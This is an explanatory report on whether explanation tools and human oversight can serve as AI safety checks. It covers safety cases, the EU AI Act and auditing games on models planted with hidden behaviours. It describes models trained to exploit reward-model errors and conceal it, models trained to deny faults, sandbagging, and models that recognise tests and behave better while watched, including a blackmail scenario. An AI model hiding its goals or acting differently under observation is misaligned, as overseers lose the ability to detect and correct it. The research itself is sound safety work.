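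A reviewer who relies on a misleading explanation isn't an independent layer. Suppose reviewers miss every fault that the explanations fail to reveal. The tests still miss 20 faults and the explanations still miss 10 of those, but the reviewers now miss all 10 too.

| Checks | Faults missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 20 |
| Tests and independent reviewers, without explanations | 8 |
| Tests, explanations and reviewers, all independent | 4 |
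| Tests, explanations and reviewers who rely on the explanations | 10 |
| All three checks, with as much overlap as possible | 20 |

In this example, giving reviewers explanations increases the number of missed faults from 8 to 10. The explanations reduce that number only if reviewers still catch more than a fifth of the faults that the explanations don't reveal. Reviewers tended to follow wrong outputs in several experiments, which is a reason to measure how many of these faults they catch instead of assuming independence.

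One way to measure the combined miss rate of several checks is to put the same planted faults through every check and count how many get past all of them. If 12 out of 100 do, the rate for similar faults is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 20%. Multiplying the checks' separate miss rates could give a much lower figure.

### Human oversight in DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned, in part, that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. To cause severe harm under similar oversight, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind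 then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). One of their main criticisms is that the case relies on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight involves. They also find the comparison with employees weak, because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, may produce more output than people can review, and are more likely to repeat the same failure in many places.

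The reviewers mention that overseers are subject to automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on automated output), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation through the model's outputs. Adding more overseers may not help much if they all face the same pressures, because they would probably miss the same faults.

The reviewers cite two accidents as evidence that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the $1 billion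 threshold that the reviewers set for severe financial harm.

DeepMind had already acknowledged some related doubts. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to approve the model or had published it only as research, in which case the gaps would matter less.

The reviewers also criticise the tests for measuring the model's behaviour on particular tasks, when the safety claim is about its capabilities. They consider the results moderate evidence that Gemini does poorly on those tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks the relevant abilities in use. They argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't justify a high-stakes deployment decision by themselves. Explanations of the model's internal states could provide another kind of evidence, but the safety case would then also have to argue that those explanations were faithful.

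### Testing the people who approve a system

A good safety case is of limited use if the person who approves the system doesn't understand the case. Some of the same researchers later addressed this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They warn that AI tools can produce documents that seem coherent but that nobody understands. They propose that each decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that its author understands enough to make the decision.

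The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to consider. The decision-maker has to show they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. The proposed tests include retelling part of the formal argument as a clear story, defending the safety case without AI help, and responding to a plausible but logically flawed AI-generated argument.

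For the knee network, an examiner could ask a hospital manager what would happen to the safety argument if the outside hospital used the same tag. A manager who understood the argument would say that the outside test might no longer reveal the shortcut. One who had only memorised the test's accuracy figure would probably struggle to answer.

Decision-makers don't have to understand every detail. They can defer to a specialist if they explain why the specialist deserves their trust. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a program calculates heat maps, but if the safety argument relies on them, the manager needs to know what the maps can fail to show.

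Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They were able to write suitable tests but haven't yet given them to decision-makers, so it is unknown whether passing the tests leads to better decisions.

### Certification and standards

In certification, an independent body checks a product against a standard. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about using explanations in certification. Many of the experts had successfully used explanations to find errors, check whether a model seemed plausible or understand its data. They were much more doubtful about using them to provide assurance.

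Some of the experts expected explanations to play only a minor role in certification, because the methods weren't robust or comprehensive enough. Others, especially those who had used them successfully, wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside tests, mathematical verification and human inspection. Nearly all said either that explainability can't be truly measured or that measuring it would at least require user studies.

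Two of the experts raised a more basic problem. Certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assume the evidence is correct. But a heat map can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer might be able to produce almost any explanation it wanted. Manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers would have to learn enough to check them.

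The researchers recruited experts through their own networks, so the interviews can't establish how common these opinions are. The point about incorrect evidence doesn't depend on sample size, though, and it applies to standards already in use. Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether machine-learning software bases its decisions on relevant data instead of artefacts. Developers who made this analysis a pass-or-fail test using heat maps alone could fail a sound network whose heat maps highlight a harmless tag, or pass a faulty one whose heat maps look normal.

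NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, with safety and fairness. It uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. Organisations can choose their own explanation methods, and the framework sets no minimum level of faithfulness.

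The ICO's guidance on assurance cases also covers the whole development process, recommending that developers start the case at the beginning of a project and plan how to monitor and reassess the system. Developers can give a plain summary to people affected by a decision and the detailed evidence to auditors. Much of this evidence documents how developers built the system, so they can produce it without post-hoc explanations.

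### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and robustness, and any known circumstances that could affect these. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore doesn't appear to require a particular kind of explanation, or any post-hoc explanation.

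*Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available tools;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
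- stop the system safely.

A heat map could be one of those tools, but having one doesn't make oversight effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess the requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen displays a warning about over-reliance, but would need an experiment, such as one with planted errors, to find out whether reviewers reject wrong outputs.

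Article 14 requires something close to independent checks in one case, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule if it would be disproportionate.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if other EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

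A bank might be able to answer part of such a request from its records, by explaining how much weight staff gave to the system's score, but explaining why the score was low is harder. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A counterfactual could help an applicant do this if the bank has confirmed it by running the changed application through the model. A list of feature scores would give the applicant much less to check.

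Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, are more pessimistic. They call the prevailing explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce their reasons after the fact, and argue that legislators often gain very little from them as a result. This objection is serious for explanations presented as the model's reasons, but less damaging to a counterfactual, which only describes what the model would do with different data.

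The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The law firm Gibson Dunn's note *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) gives the original dates and reports that preparations were visibly behind schedule by late 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
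| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The knee network would probably count as a medical device or part of one, so the later date would apply. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient probably couldn't use it to demand an explanation of the network's diagnosis.

Even for people it covers, the right in Article 86 appears to have little practical effect before December 2027. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification and Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't listed as postponed, but it depends on the postponed classification.

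### Evidence of discrimination

A company accused of discrimination might present an explanation in which gender or ethnicity has a score near zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (Vale, El-Sharif and Ali, 2022) examines whether such evidence can meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. It concludes that post-hoc methods are often useful but can't guarantee correct findings, so they shouldn't be the only safeguard of fairness in high-stakes decisions.

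Direct discrimination, one of the two main kinds in EU law, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Whether it has occurred is largely a question about causes, and *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) notes that most explanation methods don't provide causal explanations. The impossibility theorem for feature attribution showed that a score of zero doesn't guarantee that a model ignores a feature.

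Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one decision can fail to reveal it. Suppose a lender's model doesn't receive applicants' gender but favours long, unbroken employment. It approves 600 out of 1,000 men and 450 out of 1,000 women. Each rejected woman could be told, accurately, that her employment history counted against her. Somebody would have to compare the two groups to find the 15-point gap, and the lender would then have to justify its rule.

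In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino describe a similar problem with the Apple Card in 2019. Women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender wasn't an explicit input. Cickovic and Serafino argue that feature attribution struggles to explain such an outcome because popular methods depend on assumptions about the data that rarely hold.

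A claimant may also have trouble getting better evidence. *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act* (2025) finds that the legal routes to information before a trial don't guarantee automatic disclosure and often involve strict procedures. The claimant could be left with only the explanation the company chose to provide, and a company that has run several methods has a reason to choose the explanation that most favours its case. A court would get more direct evidence of how the system treats people from approval rates for each group, and from the results of running matched applications that differ only in a protected characteristic or a likely proxy for it.

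## Explanation tools in audits of language models

An auditor who checks a lender's model for discrimination knows what to compare, but an auditor of a language model may not know what kind of fault to look for. The model can write almost anything, and a fault may appear only on one topic or with one kind of user. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the tools are weak. Researchers therefore test auditing tools on planted-behaviour models, which they have trained to have a known fault.

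### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can compare how often investigators find it with and without a particular tool. The improvement is called the tool's uplift.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first large auditing game in 2025, on a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this model, describe its hidden objective as exploiting the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The model first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion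 to recommending a visit to the doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success on this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data, where an investigator could find the invented paper. Outside auditors rarely have that access. In another game from 2025, investigators with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The objective that the four teams looked for was unusually hard to find, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several later exercises with misaligned models, but says this was the only one in which the company worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover.

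Human investigators can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. One game with four teams can't establish which tools helped, so later studies use AI agents as investigators and repeat the search many times.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

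The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted it with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents that described it. After this step, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model with something serious to hide might not do. So the researchers trained some models to imitate evasive answers and trained others with a method that also penalised confessions, which made them more secretive.

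The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

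Three of the tools change the format of the conversation to get around the model's training to be evasive. Text completion makes the model continue raw text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. The researchers tested two versions of each tool. In one, the investigator wrote every prompt itself, and in the other, a helper model generated varied prompts and returned all the results.

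| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and records of automated tests by a program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

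The 58.0% figure partly reflects how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion with a helper succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, because that training resembles continuing a document. The three prompting tools helped much less with models trained on conversations.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict. On document-trained models that had only learned to imitate evasive answers, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, they changed it by about one point. On models trained with a penalty for confessing, the average was 3 to 4 points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

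The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. Nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate on these models, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those a future model might hide, so a tool that works only on the easiest group may be of little practical use.

White-box tools made a large difference in individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which displayed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling and a helper, so even here prompting worked at least as well as the white-box tools. None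 of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of that model, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can display good evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

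Sometimes the investigator hardly uses the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator had prefilling, it often forced the model to begin with words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the investigator from a search that was working. Petri's records helped it identify a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, with 41 successes in 64 runs instead of 17. But they made it worse at identifying a model that withholds information to protect animals, with 37 successes instead of 60. Investigators with these records questioned the target about a third as often, and many pursued ideas from the records, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty was worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

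Finally, recognising that evidence fits a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. The engineer who sees a bright tag in a heat map also has to think of a hypothesis that would explain it.

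The gap may be smaller for a better investigator. Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available now, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on how a tool presents its results. A better investigator would presumably also learn more from ordinary chat, so the tools could help it either more or less than they help Haiku 4.5.

### When a model can explain itself

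A white-box tool may seem useful in an auditing game only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by deciding in advance what a model will output when asked about itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each input has ten named fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them.

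In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully by naming the fields they used. Another third learned to give confident but false explanations that named other fields, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned only to make the decisions.

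An AI agent then saw ten inputs with the target model's decisions, plus the output of one tool for those inputs. The agent wrote down its guess at the rule, and another model applied this rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the target model's decisions that this second model predicted correctly, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly two percentage points either way.

| Added to the ten examples | No trained explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
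|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of itself were true, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When its explanations were absent or false, gradients and relevance patching, a related attribution method, added about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable improvement. An AI research agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to improve on relevance patching, but gained only another one or two points.

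The gradient-based methods revealed more than the gain in accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the agent identified the fields in the rule, using F1, a measure that penalises missed fields and wrongly named ones. Without trained explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. But knowing the fields isn't enough to predict the decisions. A tree that uses four fields has 15 branching points, and the agent had only ten examples to work out what happens at each.

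To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers scored each field from each tool's output and analysed what made the scores vary. For relevance patching, more than half of the variation in scores came from whether the field was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, 47% came from which field it was and only 2% from whether the rule used it. The logit lens therefore showed that the model had represented a field such as a car's colour, but gave almost no indication of whether the colour affected the decision.

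Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. Let D be the examples that the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation of itself, and W the tool's output. X is a new input, and Y is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, as well as the new input. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

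The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information about the decision that the tool's output adds to the examples, the explanation and the new input. A tool can improve predictions only to the extent that it supplies relevant information that the auditor couldn't get by observing the model and asking it. If a truthful explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points.

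Extra information can mislead a real auditor, although the left side of the formula implies that it never hurts. That implication holds only for an ideal auditor, who ignores whatever is useless. In Pando, agents that read false explanations did slightly worse than agents that read none, and in AuditBench, steering towards honesty cut the success rate by more than a third.

Pando is a favourable setting for attribution, because every input has ten clearly labelled fields and the rule uses at most four. The models have only two billion parameters, and the agent, unlike a real auditor, couldn't choose its examples. But most tools failed even in this simple setting, which is a reason to doubt that they would identify the causes of decisions in larger models.

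### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that arise naturally. Their automated system, CHIVE, runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

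In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the function does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, but multiplier and offset didn't. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

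The researchers then tested whether white-box tools help predict such effects. An AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. The edits in the second group were still plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

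None of the three tools produced any uplift. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. They had little reason to want this result, since some of them had helped to develop activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders.

The tools' output sometimes corrected the predictor's answer, but just as often it misled the predictor or omitted relevant information. The output usually mentioned both what was being edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. A description might mention parameter names and a numerical range, for example, leaving the predictor to guess whether one caused the other.

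The predictor could read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment it was trying to predict. A real auditor can do both. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at about $1 to $2, so an auditor who suspects the parameter names can rename them and get a direct answer. Suspecting them in the first place is harder, and this experiment didn't test whether the tools help with that.

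### An audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Natural-language autoencoders have done better in audits where people use them to suggest a cause and then check that cause by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several examples from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English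 with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

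The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

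To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description at any point referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) were also counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

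Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers used three comparisons to corroborate the measure:

- **Tests and real use.** Signs of awareness were generally more common in evaluations than in ordinary use.
- **Steering.** Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations made the signs more common, and subtracting it made them less common.
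- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

All three results support the same conclusion, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that the tool only recognises the style of exam questions. Such a tool would also respond differently to real conversations and rewritten prompts. The steering result avoids this problem but mainly shows that the tool can detect a direction the researchers added themselves.

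The measure's absolute value also means little, because it counts a response if even one description refers to a test. If each description has a 0.08% chance of wrongly referring to a test, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 descriptions is 4%. With a 0.2% chance, it is almost 10%, so a tiny rise in the error rate could look like a rise in awareness. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 points covered only a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

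AI agents also audited the model from the 2025 game. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools couldn't do reliably. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions linking this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

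The autoencoder's benefit depended on what else the agents had. When they could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the invented paper, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. It mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its underlying cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward model. An auditor who chose that layer could have missed the cause.

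These successes are compatible with the failure in the CHIVE study. In the 2025 model, a single idea, the bias of reward models, connected dozens of habits, so a description only had to mention that idea to be useful. In the language-switching case, repeated mentions of Russian gave the researchers a hypothesis to check in the training data. But predicting the effect of an edit requires causal information, which descriptions of activations rarely include.

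### How planting a fault changes the test

Results from models with planted behaviours may not apply to natural faults, because the training that plants a behaviour can change the rest of the model. In *AuditBench*, success rates depended heavily on the training method used. The average across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

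Wang, Bau and Wallace examined this side damage in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026). They argue that researchers should check whether a model with a planted behaviour still has its general knowledge, converses well, and produces natural-looking reasoning and activations. They tested 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanations. Compared with the original model, these scored 85.7% on conversation quality but only 46.7% on the naturalness of their written reasoning. Some had such a strong tendency to answer "yes" or "no" that they gave no reason even when prompted for one.

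They then retrained the 80 models with the same hidden rules but a different method, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another instead of imitating examples. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens also tended to become more useful for recovering the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. The training method may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

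The same pattern appeared in 19 versions of another small model with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens revealed a quirk better when the version's general knowledge was closer to the original model's (correlation 0.76). The exact figure is uncertain because the sample is small and includes only three quirks.

A planted fault can also be easier to find than a natural one. Training on a single behaviour tends to change a small part of the model's activations, and this change can reveal the subject of the training. Training on documents left visible traces like this in the models with harmless quirks. A natural fault may come from many examples scattered across an enormous training set and leave no such trace. Since damage can hide a behaviour and narrow training can expose it, an auditor can't correct for planting by assuming that real audits are always harder, or always easier, than audits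 of planted faults.

Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

Here W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the weights after planting, and q is a number from 0 to 1. A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to look for a value that keeps enough of both. They applied this method to models with medical biases, such as one that tends to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Such a bias resembles the hospital tag more than most planted faults do, because a medical model could plausibly learn it from its data. An AI auditor's success again varied with how well the models kept their other abilities.

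Natural faults such as Gemma's error avoid these problems, but an auditor who studies only natural faults can't know how many others remain undiscovered, so auditors still need planted faults to estimate how much an audit misses. Researchers can make those estimates more credible by planting each behaviour in several ways and reporting the results separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

### How developers use the tools now

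Developers mostly use explanation tools to investigate suspicious behaviour and to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic reports that interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6. The company considers it likely, though not certain, that this would have caught harmful goals that were active in many kinds of conversation. It doesn't think this likely for goals that appear only in situations the researchers didn't examine, a limitation that heat maps share.

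Anthropic ran most of its important safety tests on Opus 4.6 twice, once normally and once while suppressing internal signals that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. Results from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, show why the second run is useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, but in about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from its activations. Changing activations can affect behaviour in other ways, so the rate in real use may not be 8%, but the original 0% was clearly not reliable.

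Other tools help developers narrow down where to look. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes collecting 35 pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts, then ranking sparse-autoencoder features by how much more they contributed to the bad ones. Many of the top features related to misconduct, with labels such as "fraudulent" and "hacker". Comparing the responses filters out features that are active in both, which is an advantage over reading a single response. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons, which need no additional training, can also help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

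Two leading teams have reorganised their research around such uses. Nanda and colleagues (2025) say that their team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they can measure whether a method helps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team has helped to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and companies. Investigators often need to find out which circumstances led a model to act as it did. Judging by the CHIVE results, they should test their answers by changing those circumstances and running the model again.

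Demand for white-box tools is also rising because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. This change is part of a broader decline in how easily people can monitor AI systems, which UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports based on tests of new models.

Natural-language autoencoders require so much computation that they are hard to apply to long records. They generate about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Agents that work for hours produce far more text than that. Developers could run a tool that needs less computation, such as a simple classifier trained on activations, over the whole record and generate full descriptions only for the parts it flags. They would then depend on the classifier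 to flag the right parts, and would need to test it on planted faults as well.

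## Whether an explanation can serve as a safety check on its own

Suppose a developer examines a model with the best explanation tools available, finds nothing alarming and releases the model for that reason alone. This decision rests on four premises:

1. **Trace.** A dangerous fault leaves a trace that the method can register.
2. **Faithful report.** The method reports that trace faithfully.
3. **Recognition.** Someone who reads the report recognises the trace as a sign of a fault.
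4. **Coverage.** The developer examines enough inputs, and enough of the model, for the trace to appear.

If all four are true, a clean result shows that the model has no dangerous fault. But a fault can escape if any one of them fails. Let d be the chance that the check catches a fault that is present, which is the chance that all four steps succeed. If p is the chance of a dangerous fault before the check, and sound models always pass, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

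P(fault | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the chance of a fault, p, is 20% and each of the four steps independently works 90% of the time. The check then catches about 66% of faults, and a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 8%. If the check also wrongly flags 30% of sound models, a clean result lowers it only to about 11%. Even with no false alarms, each step would have to work about 99% of the time for a clean result to lower the chance of a fault to 1%.

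### Faults that leave nothing to find

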